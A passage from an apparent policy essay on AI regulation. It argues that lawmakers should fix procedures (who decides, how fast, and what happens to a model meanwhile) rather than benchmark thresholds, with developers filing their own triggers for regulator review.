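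The argument for discretion is that legislators would probably choose the wrong trigger. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards too optimistic when the technology changes so fast, and the companies' experience supports her. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in seven weeks. If legislators had copied xAI's limit on dishonesty into law in 2025, they would have tied releases to a test that critics thought had almost nothing to do with catastrophe. A legislature may need years to drop a poor test, which a company can do in an afternoon. A fixed list of triggers would also miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, so officials need some power to respond to those.

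These objections are strongest against putting scores in a statute. They are much weaker against fixing who decides, how quickly, and what happens to the model in the meantime, because those rules don't go out of date when a benchmark does. Legislators could require each developer to file its own triggers and responses with the regulator before the main tests begin, and to keep them for that model. The regulator could still choose a stricter or more lenient response than the planned one if it gave written reasons within a set number of days. A badly chosen trigger would then affect only one model, rather than staying in force until Congress changed the law.

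Developers would have an incentive to file lenient triggers, so the regulator would need the power to reject them before testing. It would also need enough specialists to spot lenient triggers in filings from several companies that each release a new model every few months.
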